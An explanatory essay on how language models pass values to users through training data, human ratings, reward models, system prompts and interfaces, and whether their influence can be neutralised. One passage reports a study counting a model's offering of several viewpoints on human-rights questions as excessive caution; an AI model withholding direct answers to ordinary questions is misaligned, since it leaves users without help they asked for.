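# Can an AI System's Influence on a Society's Values Be Eliminated, or Only Governed?

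## How an AI system carries values to the people who use it

Large language models generate the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and in the writing aids inside email programs and social networks. People use them to write to each other, learn and make decisions. On contested questions, the models' answers often favour one side. Some people think that a society using these models will inevitably absorb some of the values in their answers. Others think that engineers can remove this influence, that users can refuse it, or that it is too small to matter.

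*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who mildly favours AI in schools and drafts a post: "AI might be a useful tool for personalizing the education of students." She clicks "Improve my post", and the platform's model returns a version that opens with "Let's embrace the potential of AI" and promises a revolution in education for every student. She finds it livelier than her own and publishes it. LinkedIn offered a feature of this kind for more than two years before withdrawing it.

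The edit may involve a slant, a changed message and a changed mind, which are easy to confuse. A slant is a systematic lean of the model's outputs towards one side of a contested question. One edit cannot establish a slant; that requires checking many posts, for and against, to see whether the edits move in one direction on average. They did on most topics that Tsirtsis and colleagues tried. The message has certainly changed, since her readers now see an endorsement where she had written "might". Her mind or a reader's may also have changed, but she could have rejected the edit, or published it without changing her view.

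Tsirtsis and colleagues distinguish the slant of an AI system's edits from any later change in people's opinions. They write x for a person's opinion, on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and y for the opinion that other people perceive once the AI system has reworked the message. The slant is the average of y − x. In their mathematical model, x changes afterwards only because they assume that people adjust towards what their neighbours appear to think.

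### How values enter a model

A model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, so it can learn any lean in that text. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training sets of three open models and used other language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The great majority were neutral, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by about 1.7 to 2.6 times in the initial training text and by 4.5 to 6.3 times in the data for later training. In tests, the classifier missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, which would understate the gap. The researchers then compared the stances in the data with the models' answers to 239 statements from European voting-advice applications, and found a strong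 correlation across eight policy issues (r = 0.88). This doesn't prove that the text caused the answers, but a base model has learnt only from text, and it is hard to see where else its stances would come from.

Developers then train the model further, most often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets out the procedure:

1. Human annotators rank alternative outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness.
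2. The developers combine the rankings where several people judged the same output.
3. They use the result to build a reward model, a second system that gives any output a score.
4. They adjust the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

It is not entirely clear whose judgement the ratings express. Coyne describes three possibilities. Annotators may be standing in for the designers, judging as the designers would if they had the time. They may be giving evidence about some fact, such as what a community finds offensive. Or they may have their own authority, like a small legislature, provided they represent the population. Developers seldom say which they have in mind, and the choice of raters matters a good deal. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority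 verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

Nor do ratings overwrite what came before. In the idealised mathematics of RLHF, which Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, lay out, the probability that the finished model gives answer y to prompt x is

π_r(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z_x

Here x and y stand for pieces of text, not opinions as before. π_base is the probability before this stage of training, r is the reward, β sets how strongly the reward changes the probabilities, and Z_x makes them add up to one. This stage multiplies the old odds between two answers by a factor that depends on their rewards, so if both earn the same reward, the odds stay where earlier training left them.

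The rewards also carry values from an earlier language model, because developers usually build the reward model from one. Christian and colleagues describe two reward models that the same developer trained on the same ratings, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom". Ten leading reward models showed the same split over wider sets of words, with Gemma-based models favoring words about relationships and Llama-based models favoring words about individual achievement. The split persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data.

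Between training on raw text and training on ratings, a model usually learns from example answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked Llama and Qwen models through this later training with 550 value-laden questions, and they conclude that the examples largely set the values a model expresses. When a small Llama model learnt from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, its average probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set for teaching instruction-following, instead raised its average probability of supporting immigration by 0.15.

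Standard rating data had less effect, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to the preferred and rejected answers mostly expressing the same values. This is expected from the formula, since the odds don't change when there is no difference in reward. On climate change, however, SimPO, a training method without the formula's anchor to the earlier model, still raised support by 0.27 with this data.

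Companies also write down how they want their models to behave. Anthropic publishes a long statement of values for its model Claude, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which says that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the document to generate training conversations and rank possible responses, so a model with a text to follow can do part of a human rater's work. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany objects that the constitution gives little context on how it is used in training.

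OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that what counts as "helpful and safe" results from "inherently value-laden decision-making". Both companies concede that their models do not always behave as intended, so these documents are good evidence of what the companies want but much weaker evidence of what users get.

After training, the operator (the company that puts the model into a product) can add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives along with the user's words but that the user normally does not see. Willison (2026) points out in *Claude's new constitution* that the constitution, by contrast, entered the model during training and is more than ten times as long as the published system prompt of Claude Opus 4.5.

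On the social network X, the Grok model adds context to other people's posts through a feature named "Explain this post". X publishes the feature's prompt, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could test it on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion. Grok's context backed the pro-life posts more often than the pro-choice ones, by an estimated 24 percentage points. The researchers then removed the prompt's four guidelines one at a time. Without the guideline that asks for insights "challenging mainstream narratives", the gap was no longer statistically significant. The study covered one topic and a small set of posts, and another language model judged the claims, but it links Grok's lean to a single sentence chosen by someone at a company.

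OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The promise does not cover other companies that build on its models. These companies may steer a model's point of view within safety limits.

The interface also carries values. Gmail offers ready-made replies to incoming emails, and *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) cites research in which such suggestions were overly positive ("sounds great!"). A user can then agree with one tap but may have to type to decline, and this matters even if nobody at Google has a view about what users should say.

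### Three routes to people

The post about schools and the Gmail reply are both examples of AI-mediated communication, which Hancock and colleagues define as communication between people in which a computational agent acts on a communicator's behalf by "modifying, augmenting, or generating messages". The agent may only correct a spelling or may write the whole message, and it may work for the sender or the receiver. The definition excludes the algorithms that rank a news feed and conversations between a person and a chatbot. Hancock and colleagues wrote that by 2020 Gmail's suggestions had already brought AI into millions of conversations.

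*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2026) reports an experiment in which 711 US residents discussed political topics in small chat groups and could move between groups. A language model suggested messages to some participants based on their own stance, and to others based on the rest of the group's views as well. Suggestions based only on a participant's own stance hardly changed people's tendency to end up among those who agreed with them. Suggestions that included the group's views reduced it, even though many participants used few or none of them. Instructing people to consider the group's views when writing, without giving them suggestions, had no detectable effect on the grouping. The choice of prompt therefore changed who kept talking to whom, and this could have happened without anyone changing their opinion on the topic.

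In education, a pupil might ask the system to explain what caused a famine. One answer begins with the failed harvest and mentions the government's grain exports near the end, another does the reverse, and every sentence in both is true. Bhatia and colleagues set factual questions aside as not value-laden. That is reasonable for a single number, such as the current immigration rate, but less so for an explanation, which requires choices about what to put first and what to leave out. A pupil who is new to the subject will also find it hard to notice what is missing.

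Of these routes, decision support has the best estimate of how many people it reaches. Ceron and colleagues cite 2025 work by Luettgau and colleagues suggesting that about 13% of eligible UK voters may have consulted a chatbot when deciding how to vote. The same research found that this use improved political knowledge about as much as web searches did, so a slanted chatbot can evidently still inform its users.

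### Where "value injection" comes from

The essay *AI Value Injection* (Reiser, March 2026) calls this way of transmitting values "value injection". The term comes from computer security, where an injection attack slips something harmful into a system that cannot tell it from legitimate input. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker puts code where a database expected data. Reiser describes value injection as "worldview where information was expected". The values are in the framing, emphasis and omissions, so checking the facts will not remove them.

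Reiser, who runs a cybersecurity company, illustrates the idea with fiction. His heroine audits the world's five major AI platforms in 2043. They always pass because her auditing tools have converged on the same outlook as the systems they test. In one scene, a seventeen-year-old who loves writing is choosing between literature and data science, and all five models recommend data science. Each gives different reasons, but none treats love of the subject as worth considering.

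The story makes the mechanism easy to picture, but it is not evidence that the mechanism operates. The essay's arithmetic uses an imagined drift of 0.04% a day, and its one supporting scientific result is about models that learn from their own outputs, not about readers. The injection attack metaphor also misleads by implying an attacker, whereas Reiser describes a drift "in a direction nobody chose".

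Value injection is when an AI system passes its values to its users through framing, emphasis and omission, without any open attempt to persuade. The term applies only if users take on those values, so a slanted answer that leaves the reader's values unchanged is not value injection.

### Influence, and what it would mean to eliminate it

Influence is the broadest term in this dispute and covers any difference a system makes to what people say, believe or value. Persuasion is an open attempt to change someone's mind. Manipulation deceives people or bypasses their judgement. Structural influence comes from using the system at all, whatever its makers intend.

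Rules for one of these can miss the others. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes a default from the first Model Spec, in 2024, "Don't try to change anyone's mind". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a later version's rule against helping with "targeted manipulation of political views" and, separately, its default of assuming an objective point of view. The edit to the post about schools would pass the rules on persuasion and manipulation fairly easily, because nobody set out to change the user's mind or target her politics. Arguably, the edit slipped past her judgement, since she approved it for its liveliness and not for its stronger claim, but she did read it before she published it.

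Eliminating an influence means reducing it to nothing relative to some baseline, which can be hard to choose. For an edited post, the obvious baseline is the user's own draft. When someone asks a question without providing a draft, somebody has to choose a baseline, such as public opinion, expert opinion or equal space for each side. If the concern is people's views rather than the system's outputs, the baseline is what they would have thought without the system, or with a search engine instead.

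Eliminating an AI system's influence could mean removing any slant from its outputs or preventing any effect on the people who use it. Either is possible without the other. A slanted answer that everyone ignores has no effect, while suggestions that take no side on a topic may still change who talks to whom, as they did in the chat groups that Huq and colleagues studied. Anyone who claims that the influence can or cannot be eliminated must first specify which meaning they intend.

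## The case that the influence cannot be removed

People who think that a society using AI systems must absorb some of the systems' values rely on an argument along these lines:

1. Every answer includes some facts and considerations, omits others, and presents the rest in a particular order and wording.
2. No such selection is neutral.
3. People rely on the answers.
4. Therefore, users absorb some of the values in the answers.
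5. Therefore, their society absorbs some of them too.

The first premise, that every answer leaves something out, is conceptual, because an answer that included everything would never end. Whether a selection can be neutral is also mainly conceptual, because it depends on what counts as neutral, but how training makes a model lean one way is an empirical question. Whether people rely on the answers is also empirical, and it varies with the task. For example, a voter may trust a chatbot about when the polls close but not about whom to vote for.

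The two conclusions also depend on empirical assumptions that the list leaves out. Users absorb values only if reading slanted answers changes what they care about, and not just what they know or publish. A society's values shift only if the changes in its members are mostly in the same direction, or if some changes spread more than others, since otherwise they cancel out. So even someone certain that no answer is neutral would need evidence about users to conclude that societies must absorb any values.

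### Why no answer would be neutral

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that no selection is neutral. They take political neutrality to mean not favouring some political viewpoints over others. One of their examples is the question "What percentage of the overall budget should we allocate to K-12 education?" K-12 is the American term for schooling from kindergarten through high school.

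A chatbot that recommends what percentage of a budget should go to schools has taken a side. Fisher and colleagues point out that if it only reports that schools currently get 30%, readers may take the figure as an endorsement. Readers also judge any proposal as a rise or a cut from that figure. Spending per pupil, the share twenty years ago or the share in a neighbouring state would be just as accurate, and each could make the same budget look generous or stingy.

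The chatbot could instead give the arguments for spending more and for spending less, but then it has to decide which arguments are reasonable enough to include. Leaving out the argument for abolishing state schools treats that view as unreasonable, while including it gives a rare view the same standing as common ones. The chatbot could also avoid the question by replying, as in the paper's example, that K-12 education serves students between the ages of 5 and 18. A voter who wanted help with a proposed increase must then decide without it. If she tends to stick with existing arrangements when unsure, the reply has helped the opponents of the increase.

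Fisher and colleagues give general reasons to expect this trouble with every political topic. One is that the political centre is itself a position. When one party wants a large increase and the other wants none, a chatbot that recommends a small increase is siding with the people who want a small one. This is a good argument against equating neutrality with moderation. It is weaker against a chatbot that describes the parties' positions and recommends nothing. In that case, the dispute is about which positions to describe.

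They also argue that taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger, citing *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010), which discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's book *The Morality of Freedom*. Raz asked whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. On Iwasa's reading, he shows that helping and not helping can each be neutral or non-neutral, so a chatbot can't become neutral simply by declining to answer. But Raz's point does not support a general rule that silence favours the stronger side, because silence helps the weaker side when the chatbot's answers would have favoured the stronger one.

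Raz also distinguished narrow from comprehensive neutrality. Roughly, narrow neutrality concerns only the help that two sides want because they are in conflict, such as weapons in a war, while comprehensive neutrality also covers what they would want anyway, such as food. A chatbot that refuses to write leaflets for either side of a school budget vote might still help one side more by teaching its supporters to read public accounts. *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* concludes that even narrow neutrality is "almost impossible", a slightly weaker claim than its title.

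Fisher and colleagues add that nobody could verify neutrality. They cite one of the philosopher John Rawls's definitions, under which a neutral state does not act in order to advance one "comprehensive doctrine" (a person's overall view of life and of right and wrong) over another. This standard judges neutrality by intent, which outsiders cannot fully know. Judging by effect is no easier, because the consequences of an action are uncertain. Rawls abandoned the requirement of equal effects as impracticable but kept the one about aims.

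The argument from verification shows at most that nobody could be sure a system was neutral. The system could still be neutral, just as a coin can be fair even if no number of tosses proves it. Evidence can also improve without becoming conclusive. For example, Tsirtsis and colleagues removed one guideline from the prompt behind Grok's "Explain this post" feature and learnt something about the source of its lean without knowing what anyone at X had intended.

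Even the ideal of neutrality favours some values, such as tolerance and civility. Someone who believes that the state should silence heretics will not accept that a chatbot is neutral when it gives the heretics' case alongside the orthodox one. Fisher and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested language models, because they had to decide what a good response to each kind of question would be. They wanted direct answers to questions drawn from the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so they treated it as excessive caution when Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered several viewpoints on 68.8% of them. Most people would probably agree, but a government that rejects some of those rights would not. The researchers acknowledge that their choices of desired response are subjective.

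They also concede that neutrality of justification may be possible for people who accept values such as tolerance. This kind of neutrality requires only that the reasons for a principle do not depend on one way of life being better than another. For example, a developer might make a chatbot present several views on school spending because voters should decide for themselves, not because the developer thinks educated lives are better. The developer's reasons would be neutral in this sense, even if the chatbot's answers or their effect on voters were not. The "impossible" in the paper's title therefore does not apply to every kind of neutrality.

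### Data, raters and chance

On the technical side, Fisher and colleagues argue that training data and human ratings are often biased, usually unintentionally, and pass that bias to the model. They say that completely removing bias "remains an unsolved research challenge". Better methods could solve that challenge, so this claim is weaker than the philosophical one, which is that no method could produce an answer that selects nothing.

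Collecting judgements from a large crowd may look like a way around the bias of individual raters. An early example was Delphi, a language model that researchers trained on crowd workers' ethical judgements. Rystrøm (2023), in *Apolitical Intelligence?*, compared its responses with data from ISideWith, a website where millions of Americans have answered political questions. Rystrøm turned the site's questions on social issues into statements, and compared the share of "yes" that Delphi gave each statement with the share of each group that had answered yes. The alignment score was

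alignment = 1 − |share of yes in the group − share of yes from Delphi|

If Delphi had matched the overall population best, no party should have scored higher than the population as a whole. On average, Democrats scored 0.11 higher and Republicans 0.14 lower. Eight of the twelve parties differed significantly from the population.

Rystrøm also tested whether Delphi was less certain about divisive questions. The test measured division as 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who answer yes. This is 1 when opinion is evenly split and 0 when everyone agrees. Delphi's uncertainty was unrelated to how divisive a question was, and most of its responses were confident. This may explain part of the gap between the parties. When a population is evenly split, a firm yes is half the scale away from the population's answer but very close to the answer of a party whose members nearly all say yes.

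The result is a reason not to treat a crowd as neutral, but it doesn't show that a representative crowd would fail, because critics had already described Delphi's crowd workers as disproportionately young and white. The visitors to ISideWith are probably unrepresentative too. Even a chatbot that matched public opinion perfectly would be neutral by only one standard, since reproducing the majority's view on school spending, for example, would still favour the majority.

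Fisher and colleagues' last technical point is that a model could be neutral on average and still give a biased answer on a particular occasion. A language model usually generates text partly at random, so the same question can get different answers.

This supports the premise that no selection is neutral, but it does little to support the conclusion about society. Suppose single answers lean by an average of μ, with a spread of σ. The average lean of n independent answers then has the same mean, μ, but a spread of only σ/√n. If μ is zero, the average of 100 answers typically leans a tenth as much as a single answer, and the average of a million leans a thousandth as much. Random leans may therefore move individuals, but they will mostly cancel out across a society, as long as people respond about equally to leans in either direction. The argument about society has to rest on μ, the slant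 that remains after averaging.

### Older arguments about machines and cafeterias

People made similar arguments about other technologies long before chatbots. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1986; first published in 1980) examines the claim that machines and systems can "embody specific forms of power and authority". Its best-known example is a set of low bridges over Long Island's parkways. Winner says the planner Robert Moses wanted them low to block buses, which kept poor and Black New Yorkers away from the beaches. Historians have since disputed this story. Winner also describes a mechanical tomato harvester that suited large farms and helped drive many small California growers out of business, although nobody had designed it to do that.

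Among AI systems, the guideline in Grok's prompt is closer to the bridges, because someone chose it, and Gmail's cheerful suggested replies are closer to the harvester. Such examples show that designs have political effects, but not that any particular effect is permanent, since a bridge can be built higher. Winner made a stronger claim about a few technologies, such as nuclear weapons, which he thought require a particular kind of authority to manage them. The case that AI's influence cannot be removed needs a claim closer to this one, that no possible design would avoid the effect.

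The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that technologies help shape how people perceive the world and what they can do in it, an idea he calls technological mediation. In one of his examples, an ultrasound scan in pregnancy presents the fetus as a possible patient and makes the expectant parents responsible for decisions about what it reveals. Once scans are routine, declining one is also a decision. The scan has these effects even if it is accurate and its makers have no agenda.

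A chatbot with no slant would still change how people approach a question. A resident who might have asked a neighbour or gone to a school board meeting can now get a list of considerations in seconds. This is structural influence, and it is hard to see how any design could remove it while people still found the chatbot useful. However, it is not necessarily value injection, because the resident may come to expect quick answers without moving towards any view that the chatbot's answers favour, on schools or anything else.

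The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) use an everyday example in *Libertarian Paternalism* to argue that some influence is unavoidable. They imagine the director of a company cafeteria who discovers that the order of the food affects what people choose. She can arrange it to make her customers better off, arrange it at random, or arrange it to make them as obese as possible, but she has to put it in some order. Thaler and Sunstein later called a person in her position a choice architect, meaning someone who organises the setting in which other people choose.

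Thaler and Sunstein's main evidence comes from American workplace pensions. Under the usual opt-in rule, employees joined only if they filled in a form. In one study they cite, initial enrolment rose from 49% to 86% when the employer enrolled people automatically and let them opt out. An employer that sets no default and requires everyone to choose still influences enrolment, which was higher under this rule than under opt-in but lower than under automatic enrolment. Many employees would also rather not have to choose.

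A companion paper, *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003), extends the point to how options are framed. It argues that people's preferences are often ill-formed, so default rules, framing and starting points will inevitably influence their choices. Framing is the closest parallel to a chatbot's answer, because any answer to the question about school budgets has to begin somewhere, just as the food has to be in some order.

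The pension figures are weak evidence of how large the effect of a chatbot's framing would be. An employee who ignores a pension form gets the default, but a reader can ignore a chatbot's answer and keep the opinion she had. Tools that rewrite a user's message are more like the pension form, because accepting the system's version takes one click and restoring the original wording takes effort.

### Whether unavoidable influence permits deliberate steering

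Thaler and Sunstein concluded from the cafeteria example that if some influence is unavoidable, planners should ask how to influence people for their benefit, not whether to influence them. They called this kind of gentle steering, which leaves every option open, libertarian paternalism. Their later book called the individual interventions nudges. An AI company could similarly argue that because its chatbot will influence users whatever the company does, it may as well influence them in a good direction.

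Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, reject this step. They accept that the setting always affects people's choices, but they distinguish settings that do so by accident from settings that someone has arranged to change what others do. Only the second kind counts as a nudge on the definition they adopt, and whoever arranged it is responsible for it. They say that ignoring this difference would, at the extreme, let someone justify killing by pointing out that everybody dies eventually.

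The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch made a related objection in a 2010 essay, quoted at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins 2018). They grant that shaping people's choices must be permissible when it is unavoidable. But they argue that deliberate shaping "still imposes the will of one agent on another", even if chance would have distorted the choice just as much. They imagine a government that flashes "Brush your teeth!" on television screens too briefly for viewers to notice. Such messages might threaten liberty more than fining drivers who don't wear seat belts, because the drivers remain in control of their own thinking.

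These objections do not refute the structural argument, since both pairs of critics accept that settings influence choices whether or not anyone intends it. The critics reject the inference from "some influence is unavoidable" to "this influence is acceptable". A company's chatbot cannot avoid framing the school budget in some way, but that does not entitle the company to frame it so that voters support a particular party.

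However, accident and intention are harder to tell apart in AI systems than in cafeterias. A developer may create a slant unknowingly through its choice of training examples. Once the developer has measured the slant and decided to leave it, the effect is no longer quite an accident. Hansen and Jespersen acknowledge a similar argument on the other side of their debate, that designers who know how a setting affects people have a duty not to ignore what they know. A developer who corrects a measured slant is also steering deliberately, although towards a standard such as balance rather than a policy.

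Hausman and Welch accept that some interventions, such as cooling-off periods and required choices, can improve people's thinking without pushing them towards one option. A chatbot might ask the voter what matters to her about schools before it answers. Yet Thaler and Sunstein's pension figures show that requiring a choice can change what people choose, so an intervention meant to favour no option can still favour one in practice.

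A company might reply that users are always free to disregard an answer. Hansen and Jespersen consider this a weak defence of nudges, because planners use nudges where people tend not to exercise that freedom. The defence is stronger when someone reads a chatbot's argument carefully than when she accepts a suggested sentence in a hurry. In *Power to Nudge*, Schmidt responds to another complaint, that nudges are harder for citizens to control than taxes or legal requirements because they are less conspicuous. This complaint also applies to framing, because readers can see what an answer includes far more easily than what it leaves out.

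### Why "never zero" does not mean "never less"

Even if no chatbot can be completely neutral, some could be much closer to neutral than others. In Fisher and colleagues' test of models from 2024 and early 2025, GPT-4o presented several reasonable viewpoints on 99.3% of questions asking for a political opinion. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 took a side without disclosing it on 20.8% of them, and Meta's Llama 3.3 did so on 8.1%.

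These percentages count types of answer and don't measure the direction or strength of a lean. GPT-4o itself classified the answers. When two people checked a sample, the agreement rate was 75%. The classification is too rough for fine comparisons, but the difference between the models is large. Fisher and colleagues propose eight techniques for approximating neutrality.

They take encouragement from Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". On Iwasa's account, however, Raz argued that a state can neither achieve nor even approximate neutrality between ideas of the good life. The two claims may be compatible if the first applies to a single dispute and the second to a whole society. If two candidates compete for one office, an answer can favour one of them slightly or heavily. With many groups and many issues, a change that treats one group more evenly may treat another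 less evenly, and there may be no agreed way to add up the results.

The same distinction applies to a chatbot. Researchers could agree on a scale for school spending, from "spend much less" to "spend much more," and measure the chatbot's average answer, so reducing its slant on that scale has a clear meaning. If further training can move the average in small steps to either side of neutral, some amount of training should bring the slant very close to zero. An opponent could still object to the scale itself, perhaps because it treats schools as a matter of money and ignores who controls them. The impossibility claim is therefore much more convincing for neutrality by every standard at once than for neutrality on one chosen scale.

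The argument requires the word "neutral" to keep the same meaning throughout. If a selection fails to be neutral whenever someone could object to it, then the premise that no selection is neutral is almost certainly true, but we can't infer from it which way users will move. If a selection fails to be neutral only when it leans towards an identifiable side, then it could move users in that direction, but researchers have to measure whether all answers lean this way.

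### Compared with what?

Even if an answer is slanted, its influence on a reader depends on what would have happened otherwise. Teachers, newspapers and search engines also select and frame what people learn. Suppose a resident would give schools 30% of the budget if she read nothing, 36% if she read the local newspaper, and 33% if she asked a chatbot. The chatbot raises her figure by three percentage points compared with reading nothing, but lowers it by three compared with the newspaper. If the chatbot had led her to 36%, it would have had no influence relative to the newspaper, however slanted its answer was.

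A person who reads nothing still forms her opinion with the help of parents, teachers and friends, so that opinion is not a baseline free of influence. Thaler and Sunstein observe that influence often seems absent only because the starting point looks so natural that people overlook its effects. In their pension example, no law of nature makes zero the proper contribution for an employee who does nothing.

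Asking people what they would prefer doesn't always solve the problem either. Their preferences may depend on the starting point, and Thaler and Sunstein recognise that planners cannot then use those preferences to choose it. The standard in their book was what people would prefer if they made no errors of judgement. Hausman later raised a similar difficulty for that standard in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, arguing that it conflicts with evidence from behavioural economics that people do not have a stable ranking of the alternatives. If they don't, there may be no fact about what share of the budget the resident would choose free of all influence, and so no baseline of that kind for measuring the chatbot's effect.

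Researchers can still compare a chatbot with a realistic alternative. For example, they can assign some people to use a chatbot and others to use a search engine, then compare their views. The search engine may not be a fair standard, because its results may lean as well. For a school deciding whether to adopt a chatbot, a more useful comparison is with the lessons pupils would otherwise have.

The choice of baseline also determines which changes count. Suppose a town's teachers favour school budgets ranging from 20% to 40%, averaging 30%, and each pupil ends up near their own teacher's view. If a single chatbot replaces the teachers and leads every pupil to 30%, the town's average opinion stays the same but the disagreement disappears.

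## The case that it can be removed or refused

Some people deny that an AI system has any values to pass on. Others accept that systems favor some values over others, but think that a buyer or a government can insist on neutral systems. Still others point out that nobody has to use a chatbot. The first argument is hard to reconcile with the second, because there is little sense in demanding neutrality from a system that is already neutral.

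### Whether a tool can have values

The philosopher Joseph Pitt (2014) argues in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"; Values in and/or Around Technologies* that technological artifacts do not contain values. A person can use a knife to peel an orange or to commit a murder, and the credit or blame belongs to the person. On this view, when a chatbot's answers favour higher school budgets, the preference belongs to the people who wrote its training text, rated its answers or wrote its system prompt, not to the program.

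In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Miller sets out Pitt's reasoning. If artifacts contained values in more than a trivial sense, people could find the values by examining the artifacts, but they can't. Pitt imagines someone looking at the plans for one of Robert Moses's low bridges and trying to point to the racism. They can point only to a number for the height, and the plans are full of numbers, including the depth of the roadbed. He also asks whose values Virginia Tech's football stadium would contain, since the university's president sees it as a symbol of prestige and the players see it as a step towards a professional career. Pitt defines a value as an endorsement that motivates people to act, and a stadium doesn't endorse anything.

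Miller replies that people often don't notice the values in an object, and that this helps make it effective. Bars that divide a city bench into seats stop homeless people from sleeping on it, and most passers-by never think about why the bars are there. He also thinks investigators can find such values when they look. For example, the design documents for one computer game that taught girls to program named gender equity as a guiding value. For other cases, Miller proposes a test under which an artifact embodies a value if one of its functions serves that value, the function requires particular physical features, and nothing else would reasonably justify those features. The bench meets this test only if the bars are not there as armrests.

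Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, finds Miller's rebuttal unconvincing but also rejects Pitt's conclusion. Pitt looks for values among a bridge's bricks and pavement, but a list of those materials would not identify the object as a bridge either. Calling it a bridge means saying what it is for, which people can learn from ordinary evidence. Heyndels argues that people can identify values the same way, from both the functions designers intended and harmful functions nobody intended. Pitt also claims that artifacts *cannot* embody values, so one convincing counterexample would refute him.

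A language model meets Pitt's challenge better than a bridge does. Anyone with access to the reward models that Christian and colleagues studied can see the preference for "Love" or "Freedom" in the scores. Miller defines a value as anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. A reward model does nothing but rank, although it ranks texts rather than states of affairs. Pitt could answer that a score is only a number until a person reads it as a value, but the scores change what the finished model writes whether or not anyone reads them.

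Johnson and Verdicchio (2024), in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, also deny that values are in the code, though for a different purpose. In their account, a value is something that people regard as important, and a string of zeros and ones is not that kind of thing. They recommend thinking of AI as a sociotechnical system, which includes the program and the people who design it, supply its data and act on its outputs.

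One of their examples is a study of an online advertisement for jobs in science and technology. The researchers designed the ad to be gender-neutral, yet fewer women than men saw it. The social network auctioned the space on each user's page, and other advertisers were bidding heavily to reach young women, so the job ad cost more to show to them. Someone reading only the code would have found an auction, with no rule that treated women differently.

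Johnson and Verdicchio aim much of their criticism at the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, who in 2020 extended an earlier account of embedded values to AI. He argues that a system embodies a value if its designers built it to serve that value and, as a result, it does so when people use it properly. A sea dike, for example, embodies safety. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody killing because nobody designed it for that.

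Johnson and Verdicchio test this account on the Iron Dome, Israel's automated missile defence system, which was designed to protect Israeli lives. If attackers found a tactic that got past it, the code would be unchanged, so it would be odd to say that the value had left the code, and odder to say that the attackers had removed it. They conclude that the value was never in the code, and that people attribute values to the system because of its effects. Van de Poel can answer this because he distinguishes the values a system embodies from those it realises on a particular occasion. On his view, a dike built for safety still embodies that value even if it fails in an exceptional storm.

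Van de Poel's requirement of intent matters more for chatbots. He considers a recommendation system that steers people into echo chambers, although its designers never wanted it to. On his account, the system fails to embody a good value rather than embodying a bad one, and the designers have a duty to change it once the pattern becomes clear. The same would apply to a chatbot that leans left because its training text did. So even a leading defender of embedded values would not count this lean as one, though it would still reach the chatbot's readers.

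Resolving the dispute about where values reside would therefore tell us very little about whether they spread. Printed sermons have converted people, though a sermon has no beliefs of its own. Johnson and Verdicchio discuss Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter to learn from the people who talked to it. Internet trolls taught it racist language, and Microsoft shut it down in less than a day. Johnson and Verdicchio may well be right that the racism was not in Tay's original code, but its tweets still exposed readers to racism.

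People who think that tools are neutral can accept all this. They can say that other people are influencing the reader through the machine, as with a newspaper, and that talking about the machine's values excuses those people from responsibility. Heyndels has the opposite worry, that developers avoid responsibility by appealing to the neutrality of technology. The reply is useful when the people can be identified, as with the guideline in Grok's prompt, but less so when a lean comes from millions of documents written by people who had never heard of the chatbot.

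The reply also doesn't show that anyone can remove the influence. Johnson and Verdicchio worry that the word "embedded" encourages developers to think that better code is the whole solution. The social network could change its auction so that men and women saw the job ad equally often. But putting equal exposure ahead of what advertisers are willing to pay is also a decision about values.

### Neutrality as a condition of sale

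The United States government has tried to require neutrality in the AI models it buys. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

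The case for the order is that Americans will increasingly learn from AI, and that a built-in agenda makes its answers less accurate. Two of the order's examples are failures of accuracy or consistency that people can recognize without a theory of perfect neutrality. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Vikings, when users asked for pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other groups.

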